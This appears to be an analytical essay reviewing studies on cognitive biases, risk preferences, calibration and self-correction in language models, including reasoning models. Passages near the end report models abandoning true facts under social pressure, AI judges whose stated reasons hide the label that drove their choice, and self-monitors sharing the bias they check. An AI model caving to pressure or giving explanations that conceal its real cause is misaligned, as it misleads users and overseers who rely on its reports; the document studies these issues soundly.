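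This could partly reconcile Kraishan's findings with those of Ge and colleagues. As Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 produced more thinking tokens, their signed scores moved slightly further from the human direction. If the models' answers were moving towards expected value, Ge and colleagues would have counted the same change as an improvement. Kraishan found no reliable trend when testing each bias separately, so it is unclear which biases account for the movement. Expected value also can't justify the results on anchoring and framing, since it gives no reason to follow an irrelevant number or to reverse the usual effect of a frame.

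### How much the models thought

Kraishan set high limits on thinking tokens, but the models did not use most of the allowance. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, because the service relaying the requests converted the limit into a general effort setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose from zero to 620 at the highest limit. DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest limit, averaging 1,555 tokens there and only 1,617 at the highest. The experiment therefore fairly tests a few hundred thinking tokens against none, but it provides little evidence about the effect of ten thousand.

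Too little thinking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ge and colleagues capped each response at 1,024 tokens and still found a large difference between reasoning and conversational models. In the same experiment, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back.

A high token count also doesn't show that a model reasoned well. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model worked out that, at a realistic daily interest rate, $100 would grow to only $100.05 by the next day, so waiting was better. It then returned several times to the question's lack of an interest rate, and finally answered "Indifferent".

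All these studies used few distinct problems. Kraishan's 12,350 calls show precisely how seven models respond to 30 scenarios, but repeating those scenarios doesn't show how the models would respond to others. Ge and colleagues used three pairs of gambles, and Payne used seven scenarios, one of them a translation. Results can also depend heavily on wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their scenarios, one model's framing gap differed by 50 percentage points between versions with the same numbers and frame. The results are also limited by the models tested. The newest that Kraishan tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in late 2025.

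### Reading more instead of thinking more

Chandramouli and Gernand found that framing effects can shrink in models that do no extra thinking. They measured the framing gaps of six models on the scenarios alone, then let the models read information cards before choosing. Each scenario had seven cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, and a model could pick up to two, three or four. The table gives the framing gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

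| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. Only two, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two, were reliably below 10 points, the threshold the researchers had set for a gap of little practical importance. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap grew again when the models were given more cards.

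The cards may have worked by giving the models both descriptions of the outcomes. One card described what each option would save and another described what it would lose, so a model that read both did not have to think of the alternative wording itself. People usually fail to do this, and premise 3 requires a better reasoner to do it unprompted.

But the cards may have closed the gap in a less interesting way. Most of them gave reasons against the gamble, and nearly all the models' choices under gain wording were already safe, so the cards could have just made safe choices more common under loss wording too. The prompt also had two steps instead of one when cards were available, which could have affected the choices. Cards that favoured neither option would help separate these explanations, as would a condition in which the models read only a restatement of the outcomes.

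The students in the same study showed a 19-point framing effect when they opened no cards or one, and no clear effect when they opened more. But they chose how many cards to open and saw the gain scenarios first, so the comparison can't show that reading more cards reduced the effect.

### Problems the models may already know

A model's familiarity with a problem could make a bias look smaller or larger. A model that has read the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle many times can answer "five cents" without checking anything, which may partly explain why errors on such puzzles disappeared in ChatGPT. Published accounts of the disease problem mostly repeat what people chose, so a model that reproduces them would show the human framing effect.

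In Chandramouli and Gernand's tests with cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96 percent of the time in every scenario except the outbreak worded as "400 people will die for certain", where they chose it in 73 and 66 percent of runs, respectively. When the researchers left out the outbreak, the two models' framing gaps with cards fell to between 0 and 3 points. The models may have been repeating the best-known example of the framing effect, or they may have been responding to the mention of deaths, which no other scenario contained, but the researchers did not test which explanation was correct.

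Payne wrote new scenarios with three options, partly to keep models from recalling problems they had memorised, and Ge and colleagues used gambles that only resembled the classic ones. Reasoning models did well on these gambles but still showed framing effects in Payne's scenarios, so memorisation can't fully explain the conflicting results.

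## How reasoning changes preferences

A model whose choices move closer to maximizing expected value may have corrected an error or exchanged one acceptable attitude to risk for another. Bini and colleagues tested models' beliefs and preferences separately and found that more advanced models had more rational beliefs but more human-like preferences.

### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

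Bini and colleagues used 16 questions from psychology experiments. Ten tested beliefs for errors such as anchoring, overconfidence, neglect of base rates and the gambler's fallacy (thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely). Six were about preferences. Three came from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The other three tested ambiguity aversion, hyperbolic discounting and narrow framing (considering a choice in isolation from others that bear on it).

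The researchers asked 12 models each question 100 times. The models came from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, with a large recent model, a smaller version of it and an older model from each. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it fitted Bayes' rule and expected utility theory, as human-like if it matched the most common human departure from them, and as "other" if it did neither.

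On the 10 belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to 2, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to 5, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all 10. On the 6 preference questions, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to 1, Claude 3 Haiku to 3, and Claude 3 Opus to 4. The table gives the average differences across the four families, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences |
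|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent model against older model | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| Large recent model against its smaller version | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last one, the rise in human-like preferences with size.

The improvement in beliefs corrects errors, because the evidence in each question supports one answer better than the others. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the questions are well known. But Bini and colleagues also asked six of the models to forecast freshly generated series of numbers, which no model could have memorised. Each number was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the last number was 50, the best forecast is 10, while someone who thinks the fraction is 0.6 will forecast 30. People tend to overestimate the fraction, and so did the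 three smaller models. The three large models came close to the true fraction when they forecast one step ahead, but they overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead or when the researchers told them what kind of process produced the numbers.

Whether a preference answer is an error has to be judged separately for each question. The next table gives the percentage of human-like answers from the four large models.

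| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious with gains, bold with losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Misweighting of probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

The first row is the pair of questions about being given $1,000 or $2,000. No ranking of final sums explains the usual human answers to this pair. Three of the models gave those answers every time, even though they saw both questions in a single prompt. This looks like inconsistent choice, although the researchers had told the models to treat the two scenarios separately.

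The ambiguity question, from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, offered a prize for each colour in turn, so suspecting that the unknown urn is short of one colour doesn't explain avoiding it both times. Some theorists defend avoiding the urn as reasonable caution about unknown odds, so whether it is an error is as disputed as it is for the Allais choices. Loss aversion is even harder to call an error, since someone might still dislike losses after careful thought.

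Six questions is a small sample. The models mostly gave the same answer every time, so asking 100 times adds little to asking once, and the difference between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus comes down to three questions. The smaller models were also not always less capable. GPT-4o, used as the smaller version of GPT-4, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge. The models date from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning models became widespread.

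Bini and colleagues looked for the same pattern in investment decisions by showing models price charts of 1,000 stocks and asking how much to invest. People's decisions depend on how visually striking past returns are, and large models' decisions depended on this more than smaller models' did. But when the reported effects on one of the two measures are added up, only Claude 3 Opus favoured stocks with eye-catching gains. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro merely lacked the smaller models' tendency to avoid them. It is also unclear whether this is a preference, because an investor might buy such a stock in the belief that its gains will continue.

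### Size, human feedback and mathematical training

Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about why beliefs and preferences diverged. Larger models have more training data and computing capacity, which may help them identify the statistically correct answer to a belief question. Preferences may have become more human-like partly because developers increasingly relied on human feedback.

The first conjecture is plausible, and the forecasting results fit it. The second has some support from the older comparison, in which DaVinci-003, trained on human feedback, showed a stronger certainty effect than DaVinci-002. But Bini and colleagues report that all 12 of their models, including the old ones, were trained on human feedback, so the second conjecture can be right only if the newer models had more of this training or learned more from it. It also doesn't easily explain why large models differed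 from smaller ones of the same generation, unless larger models learn their raters' preferences more accurately.

Reasoning models seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the leading reasoning models chose between gambles almost as an expected-value maximiser would. Mathematical training is a likely cause, because it rewards a model for treating a question as a calculation with one right answer, and expected value is the standard calculation for a gamble. Size, human feedback and mathematical training may therefore affect preferences in different directions. None of these experiments varied all three in the same model, so the strength of each effect is still a guess.

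A model can also move towards expected value without becoming rational in Bini and colleagues' sense. In the $1,000 and $2,000 questions, every option is worth $1,500 on average, so expected value doesn't favour any of them. A model that took the gamble both times would be ranking the options consistently, but the researchers would have classed its answers as "other", because they counted only the cautious choice in both questions as rational.

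Suppose a model prefers a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100, and after training in mathematics prefers the gamble, which is worth $50 on average. If its earlier choice depended on which option came first, the training has corrected an error. But if the model understood the odds and consistently preferred the guaranteed $40, the training has changed a value, and neither choice is a mistake. Ge and colleagues' results probably include both kinds of change. The order of the options affected their reasoning models much less, which is a correction. Those models' choices also correlated more with expected value, but that doesn't by itself show that anything was wrong before.

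Bini and colleagues tried to make models follow expected utility by telling them to think of themselves as rational investors who use it. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. The models also labelled each answer as intuitive or analytical. On preference questions, answers labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational, although a model's label is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

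On the three prospect theory questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement, and adding a summary of the human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points. The summary may have made the models more likely to choose as people do, despite the instruction. Even when given the expected-utility standard and a method for meeting it, the models mostly kept their preferences. This could mean that the preferences were not errors by the models' own standards, or that the models were poor at applying the method.

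### Writing out reasons before choosing an investment

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured preferences more directly. They had 12 models choose between two investments, A and B, each described by its expected return *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of that return, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning. For open models, the researchers could read the score that the model gave to each possible token, so they knew how strongly it favoured A and not only that it chose A. They fitted the scores with this formula:

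log odds of choosing A = *α* + *κ* × [(*μ*A − *μ*B) − *β* × (*R*A − *R*B)], where *R* = *σ*² + *μ*²

Here *β* is risk aversion, *κ* is decisiveness (how strongly a difference in value affects the choice), and *α* is bias toward the option listed first. A model that ignored the order of the options would have an *α* of zero.

All 12 models were risk-averse, with *β* ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose A returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 15, and B returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. *R* is 289 for A and 1,044 for B, so the two are equally good when *β* is 4 ÷ 755, or about 0.0053. Ignoring any effect of position, Qwen3 8B would favour B and Ministral 3 8B would favour A, and neither choice would be an error.

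In a robustness check, Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Each cell shows the estimate without written reasoning, followed by the estimate with it.

| Model | Decisiveness (*κ*) | Risk aversion (*β*) | Pull of first position (*α*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.17 → 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.38 → 1.52 |
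| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.72 → 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 → 0.61 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.30 → −1.14 |

All four models became more decisive, though Gemma 2 barely changed. A model can become more decisive about good or bad choices, so this is different from correcting an error or changing a value.

With reasoning, risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. The models probably had no settled attitude to risk for reasoning to change. The wording of the prompt mattered more than reasoning did. Presenting the same investments as a compact list, without reasoning, cut Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion from 0.0091 to 0.0002 and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0043.

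The stronger pull of position is an error that reasoning added. By the formula, Llama 3.1 8B would pick the first of two equally good investments 54 percent of the time without reasoning and 93 percent of the time with it. Greater decisiveness doesn't explain this, because the pull of position also grew relative to the pull of return. Dividing *α* by *κ* expresses the pull of position in terms of return, and for Llama, being listed first was worth roughly as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of return without reasoning and 14 with it. The ratio also grew in size for the other three models. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasons may rationalise the position bias. Qwen3's apparent switch towards the second position is less certain, because the model already favoured that position without reasoning on a different selection of investments.

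This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who found that option order hardly affected leading reasoning models. But Buchanan and Foster asked small models for an explanation and did not compare models with and without reasoning training. A model that has learned to write plausible reasons, but not to check them, could easily argue for the first option it reads.

Training changed preferences far more precisely than reasoning did. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On investments not seen in training, the resulting models had measured levels of 0.00009 and 0.0046. The fine-tuning also penalised position effects, and both models then treated identical investments almost equally. In this narrow setting, developers could separately set the model's attitude to risk and largely remove position effects, without making it reason for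 longer.

### Steadier preferences in larger models

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mateusz Cedro and colleagues gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a discount in return for a longer wait. Larger and newer models had sharper and more consistent preferences than smaller and older ones. This suggests that greater capability removes one kind of error, inconsistency, even if it doesn't change what models prefer.

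A consistent preference need not be sensible or shared by the user. Reusens and colleagues also cite work in which language models discounted the future more steeply than people do but chose between gambles more consistently. Steep discounting is consistent if the rate is constant, so more capability could make such a preference firmer without making it more human.

A forced choice between two options can mislead because it always produces an answer, whether or not the model has a preference. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments, several models strongly favoured one position. Like DaVinci's habit of picking the last option, this could be mistaken for a real preference, so Buchanan and Foster asked every question in both orders. They found that position decided the answer in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk,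 in 14 percent of comparisons that required a trade-off, and in 42 percent of comparisons where the two were about equally good.

None of the 12 models preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and circular preferences were rare in nearly all of them. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both others changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

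The score depends on the absolute change in the log odds, and Gemma 4 is almost 40 times as decisive as the smaller and older Llama model. The same proportional change lowers Gemma 4's score far more, so Llama's higher score does not show that it is more rational. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one model to the same risk aversion but four times the decisiveness, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. A model that chooses nearly at random can look unaffected by irrelevant options. Comparisons of consistency between large and small models therefore need to separate stable values from decisiveness, which a single score does not do.

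### Cooperation in economic games

Preferences about other people raise a different difficulty, because the "rational" choice depends on whose welfare counts. In a typical cooperation game, each of four players has 100 points and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each point put in the pot returns two points to the group but only half a point to the player who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 200 points. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends with 250 and the others with 150. If nobody gives anything, each ends with 100.

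In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six games about cooperation and punishment. In repeated play, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. The title refers to a finding that people tend to give when they decide quickly and keep more when they deliberate, though Li and Shirado note that researchers still dispute how to interpret it.

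Whether the reasoning models corrected an error depends on their goal. In a game played once, giving is a mistake for a player who cares only about its own points, and a model that works this out has corrected the mistake. But if the player cares about the group, giving everything was right, and a model that reasons its way to keeping its points has changed its value or overlooked it. In repeated games, cooperation can earn even a selfish player more points if the others respond in kind, so a model that reasons one round at a time may be making a strategic error.

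The lower earnings don't settle this, because a group can do worse even when each member has chosen well for itself, as the example with the pot shows. It would help to tell the models to maximise either their own total or the group's, and then vary the reasoning. If the gap in cooperation disappeared, the reasoning models had probably inferred a different goal from the other models when none was stated. They may have treated the game as an economics textbook exercise, in which players are usually assumed to be selfish.

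### Acts, omissions and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral questions in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans in their first study. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people.

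A second study with 490 people found the stronger omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. Rephrasing a question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action was the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

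The preference for "no" is an error on any moral theory. Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. It has advised against the only two options, and no stable view about reporting explains that. The omission bias, however, may be a consistent moral view, like that of the parent who accepts the figures but refuses the vaccine, though stricter than most people's. Calling it amplified assumes that the human level is right. The altruism on the other dilemmas is more plausibly a difference in values than an error, and it isn't obviously undesirable.

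These experiments compare models with people, not models that reason more with models that reason less, so they can't show how reasoning would affect either bias. The models here were altruistic, while reasoning models were less cooperative in Li and Shirado's games. A generous default that developers' training instills and longer reasoning weakens could explain both results, but the tasks are too different to establish this. On the moral dilemmas, a model that detected it had answered "no" to opposite questions would have a clear reason to change one of its answers, but it would need a moral argument before it had any reason to change a preference for inaction.

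## Whether a system can notice and correct its own biases

A model that has answered "no" to two opposite questions can fix the contradiction only if it notices it and changes one of its answers. Premises 3 and 4 require these two abilities, which correspond to monitoring and control in metacognition. Researchers usually measure monitoring by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. They measure control by letting the model withdraw or change its answers and checking whether it picks out the wrong ones. Most of these tests use ordinary factual and reasoning questions, so they are better evidence of whether a model can spot mistakes in general than of whether it can spot a bias.

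### What confidence can reveal

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90 percent confidence in every answer, and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. All the answers in this example fall into one group, so the error is 0.20.

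Stating 70 percent every time would bring the error to zero without helping to identify the wrong answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

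| Stated confidence (70 of 100 answers right) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Measures of calibration and sensitivity can improve even when a model's self-monitoring does not. If a model always states 90 percent confidence and its accuracy rises from 70 to 85 percent, its calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Sensitivity also depends on ability at the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that comparisons have to allow for task performance, because otherwise a better score could reflect greater skill instead of better self-monitoring.

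### Whether reasoning models know when they are wrong

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be off, because the main tables give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical figures on every measure, which is probably a copying error. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the better calibration. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57 percent right and its ordinary counterpart got 64 percent, but GLM-Z1 had the lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

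To find out what improved calibration, Yoon and colleagues cut parts out of one model's written reasoning and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows the model's results on a set of trivia questions.

| Reasoning the model could use | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
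| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours, such as trying other answers and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the detours raised the model's calibration error almost fourfold, while removing its explicit self-assessment made little difference. Its confidence seems to have depended mainly on whether it had considered other answers. This supports premise 3 for cases where a model's reasoning naturally produces a rival answer. In the disease problem, the model would have to think of a different description of the same outcomes, which these trivia questions don't test.

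Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 often stated more than 85 percent confidence even when they were wrong. More reasoning improved calibration when it also made the answers more accurate. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5. On hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose, and calibration error grew by more than accuracy did.

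Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. As effort increased, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on this measure, because any confidence in a wrong answer counts as error, but the increase means that o3-mini became more confident in its wrong answers when it reasoned for longer.

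The two studies are compatible because a model can be less overconfident than its ordinary counterpart and still be badly overconfident. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models were well calibrated and whether more thinking would help. In Yoon and colleagues' study, the reasoning models rarely stated confidence below 55 percent, and forcing them to think longer did not reliably improve their calibration.

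*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that favours reasoning models. Across six sets of questions, the 11 models tested had an average confidence of 88 percent and an average accuracy of 79 percent. In one set, LifeEval, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US government life tables, so they could vary the difficulty without changing the topic.

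The five reasoning models and six chat models made almost equally good guesses on LifeEval, but the average calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The chat models also adjusted their confidence less as the questions got harder. For each 10-point fall in the best achievable score, the chat models became about 7 points more overconfident and the reasoning models less than 2. A model that didn't adjust its confidence at all would become about 10 points more overconfident. People also become more overconfident as questions get harder, which is called the hard-easy effect, so this human-like bias was weaker in the reasoning models. Reasoning training may not be the whole cause, since the chat group also included smaller and older models.

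More reasoning can make a model's calibration worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Liu and colleagues report that long reasoning can impair a model's self-assessment even when it improves the answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests this might happen because a model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its output, and that text may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

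Developers can also train calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's confidence before and after it thinks, and reports better calibration with little loss of accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that first teaches models to use a wider range of confidence levels, and reports gains in calibration and sensitivity across 16 benchmarks. Better monitoring may therefore depend on training for it as well as on better reasoning.

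### Acting on doubt

Monitoring its own answers helps a model little if it doesn't act on what it finds. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* gave 20 models 524 questions and, after most answers, asked the model whether it wanted to keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on being right. The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn, so a model that keeps or withdraws every answer scores zero.

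| Model | Rank for accuracy | Withdrawal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |

The more accurate models were often worse at choosing which answers to withdraw. The thinking version of Qwen 80B was more accurate than the ordinary version but kept nearly all of its answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, even though it got every question right on four of the five tasks. These two reasoning models may have had some ability to detect their own errors, but their withdrawals barely reflected it.

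The scores come from single runs, and accurate models made few mistakes to test. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all but two of 88 questions correctly (97.7 percent). Its 93-point gap on that task comes from withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. Even so, three-quarters of the answers it withdrew were right. Replacing all eight would have lost six right answers and corrected at most two wrong ones.

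In another task, models could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint first for half credit, or decline to answer for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6 percent of the questions directly. Jon-Paul Cacioli, who built the test battery, counts this as a failure to regulate. But Sonnet averaged 0.91 out of 1, so answering directly was usually the better choice.

The result closest to premise 3 comes from six questions designed to tempt models into a wrong answer. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Six questions is a small sample, but these models gave no sign of doubt on the kind of problem where a bias would affect the answer.

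### Rereading and revising

Asking models to review their finished reasoning had mixed effects on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the reasoning from its first attempt and asked for a new confidence level, without letting it change the answer. A neutral request slightly increased calibration error on average. A request to look for flaws reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

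Asking the models for flaws may have improved their calibration by lowering their confidence in everything, without helping them find their mistakes. Such a general loss of confidence would improve the calibration of any overconfident model. In the earlier example, cutting every stated confidence from 90 to 70 percent removes the calibration error without identifying a single wrong answer. Mei and colleagues did not report a measure of sensitivity that would separate the two explanations. The strictest request slightly worsened calibration on the easiest of the three question sets, as a general loss of confidence would.

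Changing answers is riskier than changing confidence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and on review it corrects a quarter of its wrong answers but changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains 5 and loses 8, so its score falls to 77. The more accurate the model already is, the better it has to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for revision to raise its score. Outside feedback can reveal errors the model would miss. A failed software test, for instance, shows that the program is wrong, so the model only has to find the fault.

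Feedback helps only if it depends on whether the answer is right. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to give up well-established facts by appealing to friendship or general scepticism, without offering any evidence about the facts. Some models eventually accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o eventually said that the Earth is flat. The newer models, from February 2026, held out longer against some kinds of pressure but did not resist all of it. The published conversations do not measure how often this happens, but they show that a model's willingness to revise its answers is not evidence that it can correct itself, since it may also replace a true belief with a false one.

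### Telling a model to avoid bias

A simpler approach is to warn the model. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for 30 biases of judgement in three models that had no reasoning training. In one example, the model estimated the chance that a new line of cleaning products would succeed, with and without an added sentence saying that a rival had just succeeded with a similar line. The researchers defined "accuracy" as the share of answers that matched the model's own answer without the added sentence. They then added an instruction to "think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts".

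| Bias | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overrating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently by its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Of the 30 biases, accuracy rose most on illusion of control and fell most on hyperbolic discounting. Average accuracy across the judgement biases fell by 4.4 points. With roughly 300 pairs of answers for each bias, chance alone could produce a gain of nearly 7.7 points on at least one of the 30 biases, but a loss of 21 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

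It is less clear that the models became more biased. The comparison answers seem to have come from prompts without the instruction. If the instruction changed how a model approached the whole problem, its answers would match the comparison less often, even with the added sentence influencing it no more than before. The scoring standard is also doubtful in the cleaning-product example, because a rival's success is some evidence that a similar product will sell. A model that raised its estimate slightly would have reasoned well but been scored as inaccurate.

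Huang and colleagues found a much larger improvement, 40.5 points, in the tendency to choose the first option in opinion questions. But their published example with the instruction also shuffles the options. A model that always chose "get better" would then pick the first option less often without changing its behaviour.

A general warning therefore does not reliably restore the answer a model would have given without the bias. Bini and colleagues' summary of human biases is further evidence of this, since it cut rational answers by about 29 points. Both experiments used models without reasoning training, and a reasoning model might make better use of a warning.

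### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model that rereads its reasoning can find a bias only if the bias left some trace there. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this with two models acting as judges, a common way of grading other models' answers. The researchers labelled the answers with who had written them and when. Labelling an answer as new made both judges more likely to choose it, but their written explanations often didn't mention the label.

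Suppose an AI judge prefers an answer because of its label but writes that the answer is clearer and better organised. This may even be true, although it did not decide the choice. If the judge reread its explanation, it would find no visible fault. Only comparing its choices with and without the label would reveal the bias, and the explanation doesn't include that comparison. Rereading works better for mistakes in the reasoning steps, such as an error in arithmetic.

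An outside program might look for the cause of a bias in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell biased from unbiased conditions. The first classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate, but they had only learned to detect whether the prompt contained the debiasing instruction. The researchers then gave both conditions similar instructions, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and accuracy was still 97.8 percent. The classifiers may again have detected the advice in the prompt, since the wording of the two instructions still differed.

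The researchers also tried to reduce bias by subtracting the pattern associated with the biased condition from the models' activations. Biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent, but the learned patterns did only 1.6 percent better than random ones. For one of the two models, the adjustment against judgement biases also lowered scores on other tests by 19 points. These classifiers and adjustments are not yet a dependable way to find or remove a particular bias.

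### When the monitor shares the bias

A more general problem with self-checking is that a monitor with the same bias may approve the biased answer. If a model chooses the programme with the certain outcome after reading that it will save 200 people, a second copy with the same training, reading the same words, is likely to find the choice sensible too. Making both copies more capable could give them better arguments for the choice without giving either a reason to doubt it.

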